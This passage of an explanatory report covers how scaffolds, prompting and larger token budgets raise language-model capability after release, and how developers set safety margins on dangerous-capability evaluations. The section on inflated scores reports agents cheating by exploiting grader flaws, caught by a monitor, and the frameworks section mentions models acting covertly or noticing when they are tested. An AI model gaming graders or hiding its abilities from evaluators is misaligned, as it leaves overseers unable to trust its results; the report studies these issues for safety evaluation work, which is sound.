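Gains don't simply multiply when techniques are combined. On one of Minerva's tests, fine-tuning alone had an estimated CEG of 5, and adding majority voting raised it only to 6. On another, adding majority voting raised the CEG from 5 to 12. The programming system AlphaCode used six techniques that together raised the share of problems solved by a model with a billion weights from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of the six lowered the share slightly when added. The whole set was worth about 6 times the training compute, less than many single techniques in the survey. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing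 returns but found too few studies of combinations to measure them.

### Gains that now come before launch

Several of the techniques from 2023 have since become part of ordinary training. One of the highest CEGs in the survey, above 3,900, was for teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions, as measured by how often people preferred its answers. Released models have normally had this training already, so users can't get the same gain again.

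Step-by-step reasoning has moved in the same direction. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research group, compared it with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch fitted a curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA, the estimate was about 9 times as much. Across models and benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with about 10 in the middle.

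Results for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, suggest that about half of this gain came from the training and half from the longer thinking. This split assumes that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed. A reasoning model already has the gain from training when it launches. After that, only the gain from longer thinking can grow, if the user pays for more thinking than the launch test allowed.

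Training may also be making scaffolds less useful. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a study of agents that do machine-learning work, hypothesizes that "post-training ate the harness". Developers now train models on long coding tasks, which teach the models to search for ideas, recover from errors and decide when to stop, as scaffolds used to make them do. In the paper's experiments, adding search trees, separate planners or teams of workers to a plain coding agent brought little benefit and often made the results worse.

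Training can't always replace a scaffold, however. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train a model to do alone what it had done inside a scaffold. In the settings tested, the model fell short even with more training data and longer training. This may be because reproducing the whole process takes a larger model than carrying out each step. But on one kind of arithmetic, a model trained to reason for longer eventually beat a model that reasoned briefly inside a scaffold with a verifier.

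New scaffolds may also replace those that training makes unnecessary. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) argues that better models take over the simpler parts of a scaffold and make more ambitious scaffolds possible, and that tasks longer than the context window will always need some scaffold. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a model released today will gain, which could be more or less than they suggest.

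### An attempt to forecast future gains

In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how quickly such gains accumulate (*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*). They were working on risk assessments for the organisation SaferAI and were concerned with models whose weights have been published or stolen. Nobody can withdraw such a model, and others can go on improving it for years.

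They listed enhancements published between May 2020 and October 2023 and adjusted each CEG to what they thought it would be on an average task. Then they had to combine them. If an enhancement with CEG c joins others that are already worth T, the new total is

T × c^a,

where a is the "composability", from 0 for an enhancement that adds nothing to 1 for one that multiplies the total in full. They put worked examples in the prompt at 26 and step-by-step reasoning at 3. With a composability of 0.5, the two together are worth 26 × 3^0.5, or 45, instead of 78.

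This gave totals of 16 for tools, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding, 161 for choosing among solutions and 169 for data. To combine the five, they took the largest in full and reduced the power of each of the others in turn:

total = 169 × 161^0.6 × 45^0.36 × 44^0.22 × 16^0.13.

The result is about 45,000. The best-fitting line through their totals over the years rose about tenfold a year.

The power of 0.6 was a guess, and the total is very sensitive to it. With 0.5 it would be about 11,000, and with 0.7 about 270,000. Full multiplication would give 860 million. There was little data to base the choice on, because few papers test several enhancements together. The researchers had assumed that LATS would mostly replace ReAct, but in one paper that tested both on HotpotQA, the CEGs were about 4 for ReAct, 400 for LATS and 1,800 for the two combined, which is roughly full multiplication.

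Lifland and colleagues concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that better forecasts would require experiments. They wanted tests of how enhancements combine, and direct tests of dangerous abilities instead of an ill-defined average task.

The tenfold rate is also a poor estimate of post-release gains. The list's data category starts with instruction tuning, which most released models have already had. The list also allows fine-tuning that uses up to 10% as much compute as the original training. Finally, it draws on studies of many different models, so it doesn't show that a model from 2020 could have used everything invented by 2023.

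### Exchanging training for running time

Gains from larger token budgets are easier to convert into training compute, because researchers can raise the budget gradually and see when a weaker model catches up with a stronger one. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos, 2023) estimated that generating many answers and filtering them could cut the training compute needed by a factor of 10, while using about 32 times (10^1.5) as much compute to run the model (inference). Combining techniques could cut training compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

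*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a more recent estimate. Ruiloba Portilla examined whether people could get around proposed legal limits on training compute by running smaller models for longer. Using public test results, he grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens each group needed to reach the same score. He concluded that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times (10^1.4) as much inference.

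His own figures for the science questions of GPQA Diamond suggest that somewhat fewer extra tokens can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many as the 111,300 needed by models trained with about 10²⁵. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the ratio was about 10.

These ratios count tokens, and a smaller model usually takes less computing to generate each token. If the model with a tenth of the training compute is also a third of the size, 14 to 25 times as many tokens would take only about 5 to 8 times as much computing. The comparison is also between different models, often from different companies, so the models trained with more compute may have been better for other reasons too. For most closed models, Ruiloba Portilla had to rely on outside estimates of training compute.

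The exchange also has limits. Scores level off after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute did better at every token budget. The exchange rate also varies by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 9 times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. On a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens, but on a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more.

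At the rate of 10^1.4, the 20-fold rise in token budget in AISI's cybersecurity tests would be worth about 8 times the training compute. But the rate comes mostly from written questions, and nobody has shown that it applies to agents on long tasks. Where agents can check their own work, the same rise could be worth much more training compute. For tasks whose results can be checked easily and reliably, Villalobos thought that a millionfold increase in inference compute might replace a thousandfold increase in training compute.

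### Better training methods

The third step of the CEG is to work out how much training compute a model would need "without the enhancement", but it doesn't specify which year's training methods the model would use. The year matters because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. In a 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI calls this software progress and includes both better algorithms and better data. A model's "effective compute" is its actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software progress.

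Epoch's best guess, given in its newsletter, is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other published estimates of roughly three- or fourfold a year. Epoch's guess is higher partly because it is meant to include training after pretraining, which the usual estimates don't fully capture.

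Another way to judge the size of a CEG is to convert it into time at a given rate of software progress. If software progress is tenfold a year, an enhancement with a CEG of 5 is worth about eight months of progress. At twofold a year it would be worth more than two years, and at fiftyfold about five months.

Research on software progress also supports the worry about small models. The newsletter cites experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continued to 10²³ operations, far beyond the range of the experiments, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. The value of a single improvement can therefore depend heavily on the scale at which researchers measure it.

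### Agent scaffolds on current models

There appears to be no published estimate of an agent scaffold's CEG on a current frontier model. The LATS figure is based on GPT-3.5, and Gundlach and colleagues still cited it in 2026 as their example of what a scaffold is worth in training compute. Their own results are about running costs, which differed by up to a hundredfold between scaffolds. They also lacked the data to tell how fast scaffolds have improved.

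A proper estimate would need several models trained the same way with different amounts of compute, each tested in a plain scaffold and a better one. Developers rarely release such a series and seldom publish how much compute they used to train their best models. Successive models also differ in their data and training methods, so researchers can't credit a higher score to compute alone.

Other units avoid this problem. METR (2026) describes one in which the tester chooses a target score and finds the least an agent must spend to reach it. This works for any combination of model and scaffold, even if the training compute is unknown. But it has no finite value for an agent that never reaches the target, so it can't measure the gain from a scaffold that makes a task possible for the first time.

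Another way to measure a scaffold's gain is in months of model progress. In the SWE-bench Verified results that Guo and colleagues collected, Claude models gained 24 points in nine months with the same scaffold. At that pace, the 10 to 14 points that better public scaffolds added for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are worth about four or five months, and the 0.8-point difference between two scaffolds for Opus 4.5 is worth about nine days. These figures apply to one benchmark and one company's models, and fixing a few more or fewer bugs would completely change the nine-day figure.

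## What a launch-time score shows, and how much margin to add

Suppose a developer tests a new model before release, and it completes 5% of a set of dangerous tasks. The developer must decide whether to release it, knowing that in a year people will have better scaffolds, cheaper tokens and more practice with the model. The release may be safe if 5% is close to the highest score anyone will get from the model, but it may not be if the same model could reach 50%.

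### The score as a lower bound

Davidson and colleagues argue that developers should treat any measurement of a model's dangerous capabilities as a lower bound, because later enhancements may increase those capabilities. The argument has four steps:

1. A launch-time score describes the model in one scaffold with one token budget.
2. After release, people will find set-ups in which the same model does better.
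3. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model will be able to do.
4. If the model already succeeds occasionally, a better set-up may soon make it succeed reliably, so even a low score is a warning.

Experiments on scaffolds and token budgets clearly show that a score depends on the set-up. It is less certain that better set-ups will follow, because a tester may already have come close to the best one. When METR tested OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it looked for a better set-up and didn't find one. In METR's usual scaffold, the model had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. In OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, the horizon seemed to be under an hour, although METR could not use exactly the same tasks. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, but results improved only modestly beyond 5 million. OpenAI also assured METR that it had shared every technique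 it knew of that would drastically improve the model's performance, but METR did not check this. This evidence suggests that the methods of the time left little room for improvement, but methods invented later could still raise the score.

Later gains may also be confined to one benchmark. The coding models fine-tuned by other teams gained 13 to 33 points on SWE-bench Verified but didn't consistently improve at related work. So a rise in a model's published scores after release is weak evidence that it has improved at the tasks that worried the developer.

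### When a score is too high

A score is a lower bound only if nothing has inflated it. Agents sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grader. METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to look for cheating by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and marked clear cases as failures. Had it counted them as successes, the model's time horizon would have been 42% longer, at 3 hours 50 minutes. On the original CORE-Bench, agents could answer some questions by taking shortcuts, such as guessing the colour of a line in a graph. A task's solution may also have been in the model's training data. METR's guidelines for testing agents suggest looking for long passages copied word for word from existing solutions.

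The opposite error, a score that is too low, is just as common. METR found seven tasks that were probably faulty, for instance because they required something the agent didn't have. Removing them raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warns that this correction is biased because it looked for faults only in failed runs.

Even a correctly graded score may overstate what a model can do outside the test. METR found that agents generally do better on software benchmarks than in messier real situations. Agents that could solve hard, hour-long programming tasks also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR therefore treats its benchmark results as rough upper bounds on real-world ability. This view seems to contradict Davidson and colleagues.

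The two positions are compatible. If the grading is sound, a score is a lower bound on what the model could do on the same tasks in the best possible set-up. But the model might do worse on similar work in the real world, where instructions are vague, mistakes have consequences and other people may try to stop it. A developer estimating real-world danger has to adjust the score up for better set-ups and down for these difficulties.

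### When a rare success is a warning

A low score is more worrying when the rare successes come from a sound method that the model seldom chooses than when they come from luck, since a better prompt or a little training may make that method the usual one. METR's guidelines list successes on very hard tasks as a warning sign that an agent can pass the test by guessing. They also list results that vary wildly between runs as a warning sign, such as scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on one task. The cause might be guessing, an ambiguous instruction, a scaffold that sometimes crashes or poor elicitation, and usually the only way to find out is to read the run logs.

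A launch-time score of zero from a few runs is not much more reassuring than a score of 5%. At 95% confidence, a model that fails all 10 attempts could have a true success rate as high as 26%, and a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts could have a rate as high as 25%.

### How far a 5% score might rise

One way to estimate how much a score could rise is to borrow the size of an improvement from another experiment. Adding percentage points doesn't work well, because a 36-point gain would take a model from 80% to an impossible 116%. Log-odds avoid this problem. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so a 5% success rate means odds of 1 to 19, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. If a better scaffold raises the success rate from p₀ to p₁ in one experiment, the shift is

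d = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)).

Adding d to the log-odds of another score gives a rough forecast for it. This is the same as multiplying the odds by e^d.

METR's scaffold work on GPT-4 raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, a shift of 0.36 in log-odds. A 5% score has log-odds of −2.94, so the same shift would bring it to −2.59, or about 7%. Opus 4.5's score on the original CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 78% when it moved from CORE-Agent to Claude Code. That shift of 1.59 would raise a 5% score to about 20%. The table adds two results from the repaired version of CORE-Bench.

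| Change of scaffold | Observed scores | Odds multiplied by | A 5% score becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, METR's improvements | 30% to 38% | 1.4 | 7% |
| Opus 4.5, CORE-Agent to Claude Code, repaired CORE-Bench | 82.1% to 89.7% | 1.9 | 9% |
| Opus 4.5, CORE-Agent to Claude Code, original CORE-Bench | 42% to 78% | 4.9 | 20% |
| GPT-5.4, CORE-Agent to Codex, repaired CORE-Bench | 51.3% to 94.9% | 18 | 48% |

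The forecasts range from 7% to 48%, but this range is too narrow. METR's improvements may have had no effect, and on the repaired CORE-Bench, Opus 4.6 scored lower in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, which would lower the forecast. Even the largest shift in the table would leave the model failing about half the time. Going from 5% to 95% requires multiplying the odds of success by 361, which would take almost four successive improvements as large as the 36-point gain on CORE-Bench.

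The method assumes that changing the scaffold shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting score, task or model. Nobody has shown this, and there are clear exceptions. If most attempts fail because they run out of tokens, a larger budget could raise a 5% score to almost 100%. If the model lacks knowledge the task requires, a new scaffold won't help much unless it includes a source for that knowledge.

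### What an average of 5% can hide

The forecast also assumes that every task has the same success rate. But two models could each average 5% on 100 tasks, one by succeeding 5% of the time on every task and the other by succeeding 50% of the time on ten tasks and never on the remaining 90.

An improvement that multiplies the odds of success by 4.9 raises the first model's average to 20%. The second model's success rate rises from 50% to 83% on its ten tasks but stays at zero on the others, because multiplying zero odds still gives zero. Its average therefore rises only to 8.3%, and a forecast based on the average alone would be more than double the actual result.

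But the second model may be more dangerous at launch. With five tries at each task and a way to recognise success, it would solve each of its ten tasks 97% of the time, while the first model would solve each task 23% of the time. If those ten tasks include the ones that matter most, the 5% average is badly misleading even before anyone improves the scaffold.

The zeros are not necessarily permanent either. On the question about the film producer George Litto, a better search query took Qwen3-8B from no successes in 128 runs to 122. The log-odds method can't predict a change like this, because it only applies to tasks that the model already solves sometimes.

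### Safety margins

Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. A developer can create this buffer by lowering either the success rate that counts as passing a task or the number of tasks a model has to pass before the developer treats it as dangerous.

Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the threshold as met if the model passed at least half of the tasks. Going from a 10% to a 50% success rate multiplies the odds of success by nine. If a model becomes dangerous at a 50% success rate, the rule leaves room for a larger improvement than the 36-point gain on CORE-Bench, but not for one as large as GPT-5.4's in Codex.

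A rule like this needs many runs to work. With ten runs, one success is enough to pass, and an agent whose true success rate on a task is 5% will succeed at least once 40% of the time. An agent with a true rate of 10% will fail all ten runs 35% of the time. With 100 runs, an agent with a true rate of 5% would reach the ten successes needed to pass only about 3% of the time.

METR (2024) proposed adjusting the score instead of the pass mark. Its example protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a human expert. Level 0 tasks take 1 to 4 minutes, and tasks at each further level take four times as long, up to 64 to 256 hours at level 6. The evaluator adds up the average success rates at all levels to get a total L, which corresponds to a time horizon of

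4^L / 60 hours.

In one of METR's examples, an agent succeeds 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the time on the first five levels and never on the last two. These success rates add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours. The evaluator then adjusts this figure for what the model might do after more training or some months of elicitation. The developer compares the result with its thresholds for keeping the weights, using the model internally, releasing it or building a stronger version.

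METR didn't say how large the adjustment should be, but the log-odds method gives an idea of the scale. If METR's improvement to GPT-4 applied equally at every level, it would lengthen the horizon in this example from 1.7 to 2.2 hours. The 36-point gain on CORE-Bench would lengthen it to 5 hours.

The protocol also includes margins elsewhere. The token budget should cost at least twice what a human would charge for the task, so that the agent is unlikely to fail for lack of tokens. If a safety argument requires 95% confidence that the model is below a threshold, and the uncertainty range includes that threshold, the evaluator has to run more tests or treat the model as above it. METR was willing to suggest only one threshold, a measured horizon of one hour, which it called very conservative. It considered a model below that threshold unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe,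 even after a fourfold increase in scale.

METR's elicitation guidelines cover easy improvements that evaluators have not had time to make. Evaluators improve the agent on one set of tasks and then test it on another. When a test run fails for a spurious reason, meaning one with an easy, general fix, they may fix the fault and rerun the task, continue from the point of failure, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. Counting a run as a success takes little effort, but it can overstate what the model can do, because an agent that gets past one obstacle may fail at the next.

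### METR's six-month projection

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR based its margin on past progress. It estimated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing and simulated many combinations of growth rate and current horizon that fit the data. It started each projection 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might have been using a similar model internally by then. For each future date, it took the horizon that only 2.5% of the simulations exceeded.

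The result was an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the horizon METR had measured. METR believed that most other ways of projecting from its data would give less than 20 hours. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for AI systems to speed up AI research more than tenfold, or to acquire and defend the computers they would need to run independently of people.

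This margin includes the effect of training new models as well as post-release gains, because it follows the trend from one OpenAI model to the next. That suited METR, which wanted to judge whether the next six months of development at OpenAI could be dangerous, but the margin would be a poor estimate of how much GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone could gain from better software. METR also warned that a breakthrough in methods or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend, and that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

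### Safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks describing how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic's framework has become less specific about tests. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research institute, says the first version set capability levels with required protections and committed the company to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.

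Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy says the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. For each threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low, and in several cases the argument must cover stolen or modified weights. The company does not promise to follow all of these industry-wide recommendations if its competitors don't.

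One threshold in the policy does cover expected progress. Anthropic will consider AI research to have accelerated dramatically if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. Since an expectation is enough, the company does not have to wait for a test result. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists several ways its assessment could be wrong. Models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, and they might notice more often than it thinks when they are being tested.

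OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) asks testers to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of a model, using the model's strongest settings and the best scaffolds available at the time. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds low enough to warn the company that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing.

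The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more explicit about margins. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to include a safety margin in case their tests have under-elicited the model, but each company judges how large that margin should be. They also agree to update their risk reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it has new tools or a larger computing budget when it runs. For their most capable models, they must update the reports at least every six months, with some exceptions.

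### Open weights and hosted models

How much margin a developer needs depends on whether it still controls the model after release. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can retest it when better scaffolds appear, and can restrict or withdraw it. The margin then has to cover only the improvement that could happen before the developer next tests the model and responds to the result. Davidson and colleagues add that developers can monitor how people use a hosted model and block risky enhancements, which reduces the margin needed.

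A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so the margin has to cover everything people may do with the model for as long as it remains useful. METR's protocol therefore says that a decision to publish weights must account for the fine-tuning that others might do.

OpenAI tried to anticipate such fine-tuning before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained the larger model to perform as well as possible in the areas where misuse could be most dangerous, then tested it. OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach the high-capability level in its framework. This test is much better evidence than a test of the ordinary model, because it closes part of the elicitation gap before release. But it covers only the methods OpenAI tried, with the resources it used.

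Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains why no test of this kind can show how much a model will improve after release. Testers often use a red team, a group that plays the attacker. If the red team is larger and more skilled than the attackers it represents, its best result is a reasonable upper bound on what they could do. For example, a hundred full-time contractors might well outdo all the lone terrorists who could plausibly try to use a model. But no red team can stand in for everyone who will do machine learning research in the coming years.

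With a hosted model, the red team can repeat its work whenever researchers publish better methods. It can read the same publications as the attackers, so it can stay ahead of them. This depends on nobody stealing the weights. If someone does, the model carries the same risk as an open one, except that fewer people have it.

An open model may also matter less over time, because it adds little risk if stronger models are freely available by the time someone works out how to make it dangerous. But the developer can't count on this when it publishes the weights, because it doesn't control what other developers will release or how well they will protect their models.

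### What published papers disclose

Judging how much room a published score leaves for improvement requires knowing how the researchers got it. *Frontier Lag*, by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, measures how often papers give this information. They used a language model to identify 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming, and to extract details of the tests. They could analyse the full text of 4,766 of these papers.

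Of the 3,052 papers whose required settings could be determined, only 36, or 1.2%, reported all of them. The most commonly reported setting was the prompting strategy, which 71.9% of the relevant papers described. Only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools reported whether the model had access to them. Of the 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on, and 18.4% of all the papers gave the date of the test. The share of papers reporting every required setting rose slowly, from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

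Even so, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts present their findings as being about AI or language models in general, not the models tested. Someone who reads that AI cannot do a task may not realise that the researchers tested a small model without tools. The median paper also tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The gap was about 1.3 times as large as the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, but this figure depends on a guess about when most of the tests took place. For papers that gave a date, the gap was only about a third as large.

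To show how such shortfalls could add up, Gringras and Salahshoor start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine reductions, for example for a weaker scaffold or missing tools. The result, 9.9%, is an illustration rather than a measurement, because six of the reductions are estimates based on loosely related results and the other three involve switching to older models as well as changing the set-up.

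The audit does not show that the papers' conclusions are wrong. A paper may have used a good scaffold without describing it, and a better scaffold might not have changed the result. Gringras and Salahshoor also expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive conclusions did, but found no such difference.

### Better ways to report a score

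*Frontier Lag* comes with a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. The items include the model's exact version, the test date, the reasoning mode, the tools, the scaffold, the prompting strategy and the sampling settings. Most of these take a sentence or two to report, and reporting them lets other people repeat the test later with a better set-up. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to enforce the checklist, and funders to require it and help pay for access to newer models.

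Readers who know which set-up produced a score still don't know how much the score would change in another. For token budgets, testers can publish a curve of the score at each budget, as AISI has done. METR points out that a single number is enough if the curve levels off early. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, a single score mostly reflects where the tester stopped, and readers also need to know how steep the curve is.

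METR recommends telling agents their budget and how they will be scored, because cutting a long run short may understate what an agent could do with a small budget. The costs should include everything the work requires, such as running experiments, not only tokens.

Scaffolds have no natural order, so testers cannot draw a curve for them. The best substitute is to test the same model in several scaffolds, including a simple public one that other people can use and the strongest one available. The difference in scores gives a first idea of how much the choice of scaffold matters for that model and those tasks. Two scaffolds may not be enough, because different models can do best in different ones, as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did on CORE-Bench. A tester who had used only CORE-Agent there would have underestimated GPT-5.4 by more than 40 points.

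### The case against large margins

A developer that adds a large margin, such as treating a 5% score as if it were 50%, may delay a useful model, restrict it for legitimate users or pay for security that it doesn't need yet. Anthropic also argues in its policy that if a careful developer pauses while others go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic has an obvious interest in not pausing, but the problem is real if competitors don't use similar margins.

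False alarms also do harm, since people may stop taking the warnings seriously. They become more likely when testers add a margin at every stage. A tester might use the best scaffold, count spurious failures as successes, set a low pass mark and then take the upper end of the uncertainty range. Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they can make a harmless model look dangerous, and the total margin is hard to estimate. METR suggests that crossing a conservative threshold should often lead to a pause for more thorough tests, rather than straight to the most expensive precautions. It also warns that a developer under pressure could design the new tests to get the answer it wants.

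The hardest objection to answer is that the size of any margin is largely arbitrary. The scaffold changes in published experiments would raise a 5% score to between 7% and 48%, and some would lower it. Most of these experiments used programming tasks, and scaffolds may affect scores on dangerous tasks differently. When METR published its protocol, it said it did not yet have a method it felt able to defend for turning scores into required precautions.

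A developer that adds no margin because the gain is uncertain is still forecasting that nobody will improve on its set-up, and for several models that forecast would have been wrong within months or even days. The uncertainty is a reason to test hosted models more often, because frequent tests make the result depend less on the size of the margin. Developers of open-weight models do not have this option and have to rely on a forecast.

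METR's guidelines suggest a way to make these forecasts less arbitrary. Evaluators would state in their report that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their margin is large enough. Later, another team would try to beat the original score, and a further check would compare the model's actual performance with the evaluators' projections. Scores that often exceeded the projections would show that the margins were too small, while developers could safely reduce the margins if scores rarely came close.
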